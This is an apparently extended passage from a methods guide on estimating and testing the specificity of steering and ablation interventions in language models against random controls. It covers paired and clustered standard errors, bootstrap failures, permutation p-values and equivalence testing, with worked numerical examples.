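| 0.30 | 3.072 | 1.16 |
| 0.49 | 3.596 | 0.64 |
| 0.69 | 3.842 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 4.125 | 0.11 |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 produced 73% of the target effect. KL matching may be part of the reason. Suppose the part of such a direction perpendicular to the target disturbs the output little, with a vᵀFv one tenth of the target's at equal length. Ignoring any interaction between the two parts, the whole direction has a vᵀFv of 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.1 ≈ 0.18 times the target's. To reach the same KL, it needs about 2.35 times the target's strength, so it moves the activations 0.3 × 2.35 ≈ 0.7 times as far along the target direction as the target does.

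An unrelated direction is an easy control to beat, and beating it doesn't show whether many other directions would work as well as the target. A control that retains part of the target is a harder test, but a small D may then mean only that the control contains much of what it was supposed to lack. The profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how common this is. Luo and colleagues also analysed the alignments only after seeing the main results, and the groups mix families that differ in other ways.

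With sign-randomised controls, the average D can hide overlap between the controls and the target. Half of the draws tend to point towards the target and half away from it, so their effects largely cancel. The overlap therefore barely changes the average control effect, but it increases the spread between draws.

Raj's results fit this pattern. Raj selected 109 operating points from the steering experiments, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and strength. At each point, Raj compared the target direction with 20 draws from each of three families: random directions of equal length, label-shuffled directions, and random directions with equal off-target KL. Raj built the label-shuffled directions like the sign-randomised ones and scaled them to equal length. The target direction shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average.

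| Control family | Average control effect | Points where the target beat the 97.5th percentile of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | about 0.1 points | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled, equal length | about 0.1 points | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal off-target KL | about 0.3 points | 92 of 109 |

D is therefore about 12 points with every family, although the target stood out much less often from the label-shuffled directions. In Llama 3.1, it stood out from those directions at 17 of 32 points, and from random directions of equal length at 29 of 32. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because 20 draws give a poor estimate of the 97.5th percentile.

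The random directions had almost no average effect here, whereas those of Luo and colleagues had more than a quarter of the target's effect. Raj's method of averaging may explain part of the difference. The 109 points include steering both towards and away from each behaviour, and movement in the intended direction always counts as positive. If disturbing the model in any way tended to increase a behaviour, the increase would count as positive when steering towards the behaviour and negative when steering away from it, so it would mostly cancel out in the average.

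Choosing the layer and strength is also part of the procedure that produced the intervention. Raj chose both to suit the target direction, then tested the controls at the same settings. Measuring the effects on new examples keeps chance results in the selection data from inflating the target's effect, but Raj never chose a layer for the controls. Any direction might do well at its own best layer, and to rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the search for every control draw.

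### Matching sets of features

Many interventions act on features instead of a single direction, and features differ in ways that a count does not capture. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin". They suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match, for example from one state capital to another.

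Birardi and Paulo's random control used the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the concept groups. This rules out the possibility that changing that many features in those layers would redirect the answer whichever features were chosen. But the labelled features might have been unusually influential, regardless of what they represented. So Birardi and Paulo added a second control, which took the most influential features, ignoring their labels, until their total influence equalled that of the labelled set.

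For US state capitals, the labelled features redirected 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% for the random features and 4.2% for the influential ones. The influential features also succeeded more often than the random ones for painters (7.1% to 1.1%), but less often for company founders (1.1% to 7.6%). The labelled features succeeded in 18.9% of the painter swaps and 41.7% of the founder swaps. Birardi and Paulo searched for a successful strength under every condition, so the controls were tuned too, but the interventions may have disturbed the model by different amounts.

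Researchers who have not matched the size of the interventions can try to adjust for it afterwards. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They changed one feature at a time and measured the absolute change in the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. On the text of the questions and answer options, changing a selected feature moved the margin by 0.187 on average, and changing a random active feature moved it by 0.146, a difference of 0.041 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067).

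The difference between selected and random features fell to 0.021 (interval −0.006 to 0.048) in a regression that adjusted for the size of the change, the number of tokens, how often the feature was active and the model's initial margin, among other things. For the answer options alone, the difference was 0.049, and the interval still excluded zero (0.014 to 0.084).

Intervention size alone probably does not explain the fall. The random features were changed more, by a median of 14.19 standardised units against 11.49 for the selected features. If larger changes have larger effects, adjusting for size alone should have increased the difference, so the fall must come from the other variables or from the regression's equal weighting of features. The measure of size also omits the length of each feature's direction, so two changes that count as equal can move the activations by different distances.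 A regression can correct only for what researchers have measured, and the correction depends on modelling the relationship between size and effect correctly.

A control matched only on the number of features can still differ from the selected group in how often its features are active. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, which also looks for features that predict errors, and tested the same number of its features as of their own at the final token of the prompt. The HalluSAE features moved the margin by 1.760 on average, and random features moved it by 0.237. However, the typical HalluSAE feature was active in 58% of cases and the typical random feature in about 0.13%. Because the groups differed so much in activity, the gap of 1.52 cannot show whether predicting errors had anything to do with it.

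### Matching on the outcome, and failing to match

KL is a useful measure of an ablation's size only if it is computed on prompts unrelated to the claim. Suppose a target ablation specifically damages performance on geography questions, and researchers match the control's KL to the target's on those same questions. They will have to strengthen the control until it changes the answers about as much as the target does, which will remove much of the true difference in effects, D.

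Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, matched interventions on the evaluated inputs to see what disagreement remained. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Several sets of weights, or codes, can approximate the same activation about equally well. Zhang and colleagues built interventions from different codes for the same features. Each intervention transferred grammatical information from one sentence to another, for example to make the model more likely to output "are" than "is". They compared each of these interventions with a reference intervention built from the autoencoder's own code.

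The alternatives were scaled to match the reference either in total length or in KL on the same input. On 304 new inputs for a Llama model, the average gap between the alternative's effect and the reference effect was 0.181 logits after matching on length and 0.021 after matching on KL. The reference changed the preferred answer on 175 inputs. The alternative also changed it on 164 of these when matched on length, and on all 175 when matched on KL.

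Matching KL did not always produce the closest agreement. On 24 inputs about grammatical gender ("himself" or "herself"), the gap was 0.047 with equal KL and 0.012 when Zhang and colleagues matched the interventions' lengths separately at each token. The original interventions pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their length differently across the tokens, and a single scaling factor cannot correct that difference.

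The close agreement under KL matching also depended on choosing a new strength for each input. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues constructed codes whose interventions had the same length as the reference at every token but pointed less in its direction. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, matching KL input by input reduced the average gap from 0.752 to 0.028. They also used other inputs to choose one shared strength, which is closer to how off-target matching works. The gap on a related set then fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and it grew on 216 of 346 inputs.

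Matching can also fail. Zhang and colleagues allowed scaling factors only up to 2, so some constructed interventions could not reach the reference KL. The 0.028 comes from the 478 of 504 inputs that matched. In the gender experiment, only 16 of 40 inputs matched, and one of the grammatical conditions had no matches.

Excluding failed searches changes which inputs the result describes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 4, 139 of the 203 failed searches succeeded, and these inputs generally had larger gaps than those matched at first. The average over the original matches had omitted many of the cases where the interventions differed most. They recommend reporting the search range, the share of inputs matched in each condition, and the results for all attempts, using the closest match for each failed search.

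Studies with random directions face the same risk. Raj matched more than 99% of control draws on off-target KL in three models, but only 82.0% in Mistral. If, for instance, the unmatched draws were directions that barely affect the model's output at any permitted strength, the matched draws would be more disruptive as a group than the directions Raj set out to sample.

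## How are the difference and its confidence interval computed?

A study with one matched control scores each prompt three times, at baseline, under the target intervention and under the control. Averaging each set of scores and subtracting the averages gives the right estimate of D. The confidence interval also depends on how the scores vary together from prompt to prompt, so computing it requires each prompt's scores.

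### One difference per prompt

Let bᵢ, tᵢ and cᵢ be the scores on prompt i at baseline, under the target intervention and under the control. The score may be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it may be a log-probability. For a claim of damage, the difference of effects on that prompt is

dᵢ = (bᵢ − tᵢ) − (bᵢ − cᵢ) = cᵢ − tᵢ

The estimate of D is the average of dᵢ over all n prompts, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n. For a claim of protection, the formula is the same, but the score marks the unwanted behaviour.

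Since the baseline cancels, it adds no uncertainty to D. Researchers add that uncertainty back if they compute a standard error for each effect separately and combine the two as though the effects were independent. In the geography example, with 200 questions and accuracies of 80%, 62% and 74%, treating the four scores in the formula as if they came from four separate sets of questions gives an interval of 0.0 to 24.0 points. Nearly half of the variance behind that interval comes from the baseline, which should have canceled. The baseline also fails to cancel if the model samples its answers at random and each effect has its own baseline run.

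The separate check on the target effect needs its own interval, computed from bᵢ − tᵢ.

### Running both interventions on the same prompts

The variance of a difference is

Var(dᵢ) = Var(cᵢ) + Var(tᵢ) − 2 Cov(cᵢ, tᵢ)

The covariance is positive if prompts with high scores under one intervention tend to have high scores under the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions, and notes that it improves precision without extra data because even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong. The same should hold for two interventions on one model, since some questions are easy enough that the model answers them correctly under either intervention, and it already got others wrong at baseline.

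For the 200 questions, suppose the answers break down as follows.

| | Right under control | Wrong under control |
|---|---|---|
| Right under target | 108 | 16 |
| Wrong under target | 40 | 36 |

The difference dᵢ is 1 for the 40 questions the model gets wrong only under the target, −1 for the 16 it gets wrong only under the control, and 0 for the other 144. Its average is 24/200, or 12 points. Its variance is 56/200 − 0.12² = 0.2656, so the standard error is √(0.2656/200) = 0.0364, or 3.64 points. (Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 3.65.) The 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 3.64, or 4.9 to 19.1 points.

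Ignoring the pairing means leaving out the covariance. The variances of the two scores are 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 and 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Their sum is 0.428, which raises the standard error to 4.63 points and widens the interval to 2.9 to 21.1 points. The covariance is the share of questions right under both interventions minus the product of the two accuracies, 0.54 − 0.74 × 0.62 = 0.0812. Subtracting it twice from 0.428 gives the paired variance, 0.2656, so pairing removes 38% of the variance. A study that used different questions for each intervention would need about 322 questions per intervention to be as precise.

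The two accuracies alone do not determine the paired interval. If the model had got 24 questions wrong only under the target and none only under the control, the accuracies would still have been 62% and 74%, but the interval would have been 7.5 to 16.5. As Baguley notes, the width of an interval for the difference between dependent effects depends on how strongly the effects are correlated. If a paper reports only accuracies, readers can compute only the unpaired interval, which is too wide whenever the covariance is positive. Reporting the two counts of disagreement, here 40 and 16, would let them compute the paired interval.

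If the model samples its answers, some of the variation in dᵢ comes from the sampling and would appear even between runs on the same prompts. Miller recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging them before computing anything else. Averaging K answers per question divides this part of the variance by K. In an example where the questions' chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance of a single model's average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. The gain can be larger for D, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty between questions but none of the sampling noise, which then makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

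When a task's answer is a single token, researchers can eliminate sampling noise by using the model's probability for the right answer as the score. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

### Prompts that come in groups

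The standard error of 3.64 points assumes that the 200 questions are independent observations. They might instead be 50 questions in four wordings each, or four questions about each of 50 countries. If ablating the target direction removes the model's information about Peru, the model will tend to get all four questions about Peru wrong together. Each group of four questions then counts as one independent observation, so the group is the unit of analysis.

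Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences, a method that comes from the social sciences. In the notation used here, it is

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over groups of [Σ within the group of (dᵢ − D)]²

We add up the deviations from D within each group, square each group's total, and sum the squares. If deviations within a group are unrelated, they partly cancel before squaring, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one. If deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, the totals are larger and the standard error grows.

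When every group has m prompts and the differences within a group have correlation r, the formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, because each prompt contributes its own variance plus m − 1 covariances, each r times as large. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The standard error rises from 3.64 to 5.02 points, and the interval widens to about 2.2 to 21.8. The 200 questions give as much information about D as 105 independent ones would.

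Real evaluations can be more strongly clustered than this. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Putting 1.88 into the formula for equal groups gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

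These ratios are for a model's scores, but an interval for D depends on the correlation between the differences dᵢ. Four questions about an obscure country may have similar scores because they are all hard, even though the target and control interventions affect them in unrelated ways. The clustering in a published benchmark is therefore only a rough guide, and researchers have to estimate the correlation from their own differences.

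In Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned without the projection. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 25.8% to 29.6%. But the model answered each prompt many times, so Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of analysis and reports an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%, about three and a half times as wide.

Repeated answers and rewordings need the same treatment. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases, and *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for data with paired questions and repeated answers. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that gives each group its own random shift. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such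 a model uses one pooled figure for the variation between groups. That figure is only an approximation if some groups are much more repetitive than others, while the clustered formula still estimates the right variance directly from the data.

### Variation between control draws

All the intervals so far, like those of Shih and colleagues, treat the control as one fixed random direction, but the claim is usually about random directions in general.

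*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows how large an effect a single random direction can have. It steered an OLMo model towards and away from an event category labelled SOCIAL, with one random direction as the control. At one strength, the random direction alone lowered the SOCIAL measure by 6.58 points (95% interval 1.92 to 11.16). Relative to that control, steering raised the measure by 23.70 points one way and lowered it by 17.78 the other. Relative to no steering, the changes were about 17.1 up and 24.4 down. Using this random direction as the baseline instead of no steering therefore reversed which of the two effects looked stronger. The paper notes that a single random direction does not characterise arbitrary directions.

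To generalise over draws, we add their variance to the variance from prompts. If the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of s and the study averages B of them, then approximately

SE² = SE²(prompts) + s²/B

Suppose s is known to be 5 points. With one draw, the standard error is √(3.64² + 5²) = 6.19 points, and the interval is about −0.1 to 24.1. With ten draws that have the same average effect, the standard error is √(3.64² + 5²/10) = 3.97 points, and the interval is about 4.2 to 19.8. The ten-draw interval is slightly too wide, because averaging several controls on each prompt also tends to reduce the prompt-level noise.

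| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for D | What it generalises over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing ignored | 4.63 | 2.9 to 21.1 | New questions, different ones for each intervention |
| Paired | 3.64 | 4.9 to 19.1 | New independent questions, same random direction |
| Paired, groups of four | 5.02 | 2.2 to 21.8 | New groups of questions, same random direction |
| Paired, one draw | 6.19 | −0.1 to 24.1 | New independent questions and a new random direction |
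| Paired, ten draws | 3.97 | 4.2 to 19.8 | New independent questions and ten new random directions |

The estimate is 12 points in every row. If the questions come in groups and the draws also vary, both additions apply, and the interval is about −1.9 to 25.9 with one draw and 1.7 to 22.3 with ten. With one draw, more questions would not help much, because the standard error could not fall below 5 points even with an unlimited number of them.

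None of these intervals accounts for variation from using a different model, a new training run or a target direction estimated from fresh data. They also assume that the researchers fixed the number of questions in advance. If researchers check the results repeatedly while deciding whether to add more questions, the intervals have to be wider.

Researchers can't estimate the standard deviation s from a single draw, so the interval of −0.1 to 24.1 depends on an assumed value of 5 points. With several draws, they can use the standard deviation of the measured effects. If the draws contribute most of the variance, they should also replace the multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution, which allows for the error in estimating s. That multiplier is 2.26 for ten draws and 12.7 for two.

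The measured spread across random directions also includes some noise from the questions. If two random directions had the same true effect but led to different results on 24 of the 200 questions, chance alone would give the measured effects of such directions a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the observed standard deviation were 5 points, the true one would be √(5² − 1.7²) ≈ 4.7.

### The bootstrap

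The bootstrap replaces these formulas with simulation. It treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population, draws many new datasets from those data and measures how much D varies across them. For a study with G groups of prompts and B control draws, it works as follows.

1. Collect the scores for each group in one block, covering all its prompts under the baseline, the target and every control draw.
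2. Pick G blocks at random with replacement, so that some groups appear several times and others not at all.
3. Pick B control draws at random with replacement, and use the same selection for every prompt.
4. Recompute the target effect, the average control effect and D from the resampled data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 10,000, and sort the values of D. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

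Each rule about what to resample together preserves a feature of the design. Resampling the target scores and control scores separately would remove the covariance between them, and the geography interval would go back to about 2.9 to 21.1. Resampling single prompts would ignore the grouping. Choosing new control draws for each prompt would average out the differences between draws over 200 prompts, but in the real study one unusually harmful direction affects every prompt.

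Raj uses 10,000 resamples that keep the steered and unsteered results for each item together. More resamples make the percentiles more stable but cannot make up for too few prompts or draws.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formulas give nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated designs, such as one with unequal groups, several control draws and equal weight for each model. Resampling both prompts and draws slightly overstates the variance, because it counts noise specific to one combination of prompt and direction more than once.

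### When the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap with few groups gives intervals that are too narrow. In one of Nadaf's evaluations, each model gave 400 answers but to only eight questions, so only eight units were independent. Resampling eight groups shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(7/8), and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few groups. If the group averages follow a normal distribution, the interval extends about 1.83 standard errors to each side instead of 2.36, which makes it more than a fifth too narrow.

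A better method in this case is to average dᵢ within each group and compute a t interval from the G averages. If the groups are the same size, the estimate of D does not change. A sign-flip test can instead test whether D is zero. It assumes that if there were no true difference, each group's average would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and it compares the observed D with the values from all possible combinations of signs. Eight groups have 256 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five groups it is 2/32, or 0.06, so the test could not reach 0.05 even if all five averages had the same sign.

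The same problem affects control draws. With five draws, the bootstrap underestimates their contribution to the variance by a fifth on average. With one draw, step 3 picks the same direction every time and adds no variance. The resulting interval is identical to one that treats the control as fixed, even though it appears to account for variation between control draws.

Rates near 0% or 100% cause a different failure. If neither the target nor the control produces any misaligned answers on 200 prompts, every resample gives a D of zero and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0, even though 200 prompts are too few to rule out a small difference. A score interval for paired proportions handles this case better. It includes every value of D that a test would not reject, where the test calculates the standard error assuming that value is true instead of using the observed standard error. For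 200 independent prompts with no misaligned answers, the score interval runs from about −1.9 to 1.9 points.

Nadaf's target intervention had this problem, with no misaligned answers on any of 83 prompt groups. A bootstrap would give an interval of 0% to 0% for that rate. If the groups are a random sample of possible prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound is the largest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no misaligned answers in 83 groups. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/83), or about 3.5%. The correction is minor compared with a D of 27.5 points, but it would matter a great deal if the control rate had been 3%.

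The bootstrap is also unreliable when the few events that occur all come from one group. That group is missing from about 37% of resamples, so the simulated values of D fall into separate clumps according to how often the group appears. Treating each group as a single yes-or-no observation and using the score interval avoids this, although D then refers to the share of groups with at least one event.

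### An estimator from a steering study

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these elements. It tests whether steering towards an answer changes the model's judgement or only its preference for a letter. The main dataset describes behaviours in context, such as cooking on a boat, which is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The model chose between "taboo", "normal" and "expected", labelled A, B and C. Gao and colleagues built steering vectors under this labelling and then reassigned the letters.

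Each unit in their data is a pair of contexts for the same behaviour and setting. The score is the average log-probability of the answer they steer towards minus that of the answer they steer away from. For pair i and random direction k, the estimator is

δᵢₖ = gᵢ(steering vector) − gᵢ(random direction k)

where g is the change in the score from the unsteered model, averaged over three wordings of the prompt. This is the per-prompt difference of effects. The five random directions have the same length as the steering vector. Gao and colleagues average δ over pairs and directions, and then give equal weight to each combination of four models and three pairs of labels.

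Under the original labelling, D was 4.63 nats (95% interval 4.59 to 4.67). Under one of the new labellings, the vector still promoted the letter it was originally built to promote, by 3.00 nats relative to the random controls, while its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33 nats. Gao and colleagues subtracted these two effects within each pair before averaging, which gave a difference of 3.33 nats (3.28 to 3.38). The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in all five new labellings. The vector clearly had a larger effect than the random directions, but mostly because it promoted a letter. In a dataset of judgements about everyday actions, however, the meaning effect was larger.

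The intervals come from 5,000 bootstrap resamples of whole groups, where a group contains all the pairs with the same setting and behaviour. Resampling groups instead of individual pairs widened the intervals by a factor of 1.09 in the experiments with reassigned letters and 1.30 in an analysis that split the steering vector into components. The factor was 1.21 in a larger experiment that also varied the type of label and the order of the options, but did not subtract a control effect. Resampling groups did not change any of the 63 conclusions about whether an interval excluded zero.

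The widening is small compared with the factor of 3.05 for DROP, probably in part because the groups were small. In another split of the same data, 1,532 pairs came from 1,392 groups, so most groups contained only one pair. Clustering could matter more in a study with four rewordings of every prompt.

Gao and colleagues did not resample the five random directions, so their intervals generalise to new settings and behaviours but not to new draws of the directions. They do report how a standardised D (D divided by its standard deviation across pairs) varied between draws. Under the original labelling, it ranged from 4.84 to 5.06, so the choice of control direction hardly mattered. With A and C swapped, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, so a study with only one draw could have found either sign.

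### Above the average control or extreme among controls

A confidence interval for D can be used to test whether the target has a larger effect than the average control, but not whether few or no controls have an effect as large as the target's. Drawing more controls makes the estimate of the average control effect more precise without changing how much individual controls vary, so the interval can lie above zero even when many controls have effects as large as the target's.

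In the geography example, the target does 18 points of damage and the average control does 6. Suppose random directions vary with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, and a researcher tests 100 of them. The interval for D is then about 4.6 to 19.4, which excludes zero. But the target is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average control, so if the control effects follow a normal distribution, about 12% of random directions do more damage than the target. With a standard deviation of 5 points, fewer than 1% would.

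Raj's results by model show the same divergence. The target's average advantage over label-shuffled directions, D, was larger in Mistral (15.4 percentage points) than in Qwen2.5 (9.1). Yet the target exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 draws at a smaller share of operating points in Mistral (70.0%) than in Qwen2.5 (79.2%).

To test whether the target is extreme, we count the control draws whose effect is at least as large as the target's. If there are k of them among B draws, the one-sided p-value is

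p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The formula comes from ranking the target and the B draws together. If the target were another member of the control family, it would be equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks, so the chance that at most k draws are at or above it would be (1 + k)/(B + 1), or less if there are ties.

Leaving out the 1s gives k/B, which is zero whenever the target beats every draw. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that this is a common error in software for permutation tests, which compare a result with randomly relabelled versions of the same data. The error typically understates the p-value by about 1/B and often makes false positives too frequent. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the 1s is exact under certain conditions, including that the random permutations are all distinct and none reproduces the observed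 case.

With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 draws, and with exactly 19 the target's effect must exceed all of them. The 1% level needs at least 99. One random direction can never give a p-value below 0.5, and the five used by Gao and colleagues cannot give one below 0.17. Raj's use of the 97.5th percentile suggests a test at the 2.5% level, which requires at least 39 draws. With Raj's 20, even a target whose effect exceeds them all has a p-value of 0.048.

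Testing against several control families requires still more draws. Luo and colleagues tested their three families at the 1% level, using Holm's correction for multiple tests, which here multiplies the smallest p-value by three. They therefore needed at least 299 draws per family. A preliminary run with 100 could not have reached the 1% level, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.030. In the run with 320 draws per family, no isotropic or PCA draw exceeded the target effect, so those two families each gave a p-value of 1/321, or 0.009 after correction. Four sign-randomised draws exceeded it, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, so the vector failed the comparison with that family.

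The p-value is exact only if the target would be interchangeable with the controls if it had no specific effect. Sign-randomised controls are designed around this assumption, but it is harder to justify for isotropic controls, because a direction built from the model's activations, even with meaningless labels, tends to lie where those activations vary most. A small p-value against isotropic controls therefore shows that the target's effect is unusual for a random direction, but not that the effect is due to the target's concept.

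If the target has a larger effect than all 19 control draws, the p-value is 0.05, but as many as 15% of all controls could still have an effect at least as large as the target's, by the same calculation as for the 83 prompt groups. With 320 draws and none at or above the target, that upper limit falls to about 0.9%.

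## What does an interval that includes zero show?

If the 95% interval for D includes zero, the study has not established specificity, because the data are compatible with a control that has the same effect as the target. The interval does not show that the intervention is non-specific either, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes drawing that conclusion as a frequent mistake. If the target ablation in the geography example truly did 5 points more damage than the random one, a study with 200 questions would still have about a 73% chance of producing an interval that includes zero.

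If the estimate of D is 4 points and its interval runs from −6 to 14, a true D of 8 fits the data as well as a true D of 0, since both are 4 points from the estimate. Treating the result as zero means picking one of many values that are compatible with the data.

More data cannot remove the problem entirely. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population, which here would mean every possible prompt. A study can show that D is too small to matter, but only if the researchers have decided how small that is.

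### Choosing the smallest difference of interest

The smallest difference of interest, or margin, is the smallest D that would matter for the claim. The most convincing margins are based on practical consequences. In studies of back pain, for example, researchers use a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. For an ablation, the margin might be the loss of accuracy at which a developer would stop using the edited model.

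The margin can also come from earlier results. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, a study of brain responses to heartbeats, used the lowest value in any of the confidence intervals from a meta-analysis. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain stimulation experiment, used the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. That is about 1.5 standard errors of the original estimate, or 5.5 points for the geography study. If a larger replication ruled out a D of 5.5 points, the original study would have had at most a 33% chance of detecting whatever difference exists. This margin tests whether the original study was big enough, not whether a difference of 5.5 points is important.

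Some researchers find no such basis and fall back on convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect in psychology. Margins in standard deviations are risky for specificity claims because the standard deviation depends on how the study scores its answers. In the geography example, each difference dᵢ is −100, 0 or 100, so the standard deviation is large, at 51.5 points. A margin of 0.10 standard deviations is about 5 points. A margin of 0.4 is about 21 points, and the whole interval of 4.9 to 19.1 would then count as negligible. Averaging several sampled answers per question would reduce the standard deviation and therefore the margin in points, although the smallest loss that matters would stay the same.

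### How to read an interval against a margin

With a margin of 5 points, researchers can read a 95% interval for D as follows.

| 95% interval for D | Includes zero | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 | No | Specific by at least the margin |
| 4.9 to 19.1 | No | Above zero, but margin not established |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | No | Detectable but negligible |
| −3 to 4 | Yes | Equivalent within the margin |
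| −6 to 14 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| −14 to −6 | No | The control does more |

Two of these intervals include zero, but they support different conclusions. The interval from −3 to 4 rules out any difference as large as 5 points in either direction. The interval from −6 to 14 is compatible with both a D of zero and a D of 12. Reporting both as "no significant difference" hides that distinction.

The second row, the geography result, supports the claim that the target ablation does more damage than the random one, but not that it does at least 5 points more. In the third row, D is almost certainly positive but far too small to matter. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study of whether repeating an opinion makes it seem truer, describes such effects as "simply too small to care about".

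### Equivalence testing

The usual test for a negligible difference is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). Unlike a standard significance test, it starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter. Researchers test two hypotheses separately, that D is 5 points or more and that D is −5 points or less. If they reject both, they can conclude that D lies between −5 and 5 points and treat the interventions as equivalent within that margin.

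For the interval from −3 to 4, the estimate is 0.5 and the standard error is about 1.79. The estimate is 4.5 points (2.5 standard errors) below the upper equivalence limit of 5, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.006. It is 5.5 points above the lower equivalence limit of −5, which gives a p-value of 0.001. Both tests have to succeed, so the larger p-value is the result of the whole procedure. For the interval from −6 to 14, the larger p-value is 0.42.

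The estimate passes each test at the 5% level if it is at least 1.645 standard errors inside that test's limit. It passes both exactly when the 90% interval, which is the estimate plus and minus 1.645 standard errors, fits between −5 and 5. The chance of a false claim of equivalence stays at or below 5% even with two tests, because the true D cannot be both above 5 and below −5, so at most one test can be passed wrongly.

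The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval sometimes matters. With an estimate of 0.5 and a standard error of 2.5, the 95% interval runs from −4.4 to 5.4 and crosses the margin. The 90% interval runs from −3.6 to 4.6 and stays within the margin, so the test establishes equivalence at the 5% level.

Some researchers also use the 90% interval for positive claims. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* compared a psychological intervention with a control intervention and found practically the same effect on positive mood (a difference of 0.08, with a 90% interval of −0.01 to 0.17 and a margin of 0.22). Under the same rule, a 90% interval entirely outside the margin would show a difference large enough to matter. The geography result would pass this test because its 90% interval is 6.0 to 18.0, although its 95% interval starts at 4.9, just below the margin of 5.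 Its one-sided p-value against a D of 5 is 0.027, which is below 5% but above the 2.5% that a 95% interval implies. Either standard is defensible if the researchers chose both it and the margin before seeing the data.

Refuting a specificity claim requires only one of the two tests. The claim that the target does at least 5 points more damage than the control fails when the upper end of the 90% interval is below 5, however low the lower end is. The researchers who replicated the brain stimulation experiment used this kind of one-sided test because they were interested in effects in only one direction.

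A small study may have no chance of showing equivalence. Suppose the geography study had found no difference, with the two interventions still disagreeing on 28% of the questions. The 90% interval would have run from about −6.2 to 6.2, which extends beyond a margin of 5. The study would need roughly 900 to 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true D is zero.

### The Bayesian alternative

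The psychologist John Kruschke advocates a Bayesian rule, explained in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, that uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), again a range such as −5 to 5 points. Researchers start with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of D were plausible before the study, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. They then find the 95% highest density interval (HDI), the range of most plausible values that together hold 95% of the posterior probability. If the HDI lies entirely inside the ROPE, they accept that D is practically zero. If it lies entirely outside, they reject zero. Otherwise, they make no decision.

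In a blog post, Lakens (2017) compares this rule with TOST, which it closely resembles. With a flat prior, which favours no value over any other, the HDI usually has almost the same limits as the 95% confidence interval. The rule is then somewhat stricter than TOST, because TOST uses the narrower 90% interval. For the estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 2.5, TOST would establish equivalence, but the ROPE rule would be inconclusive.

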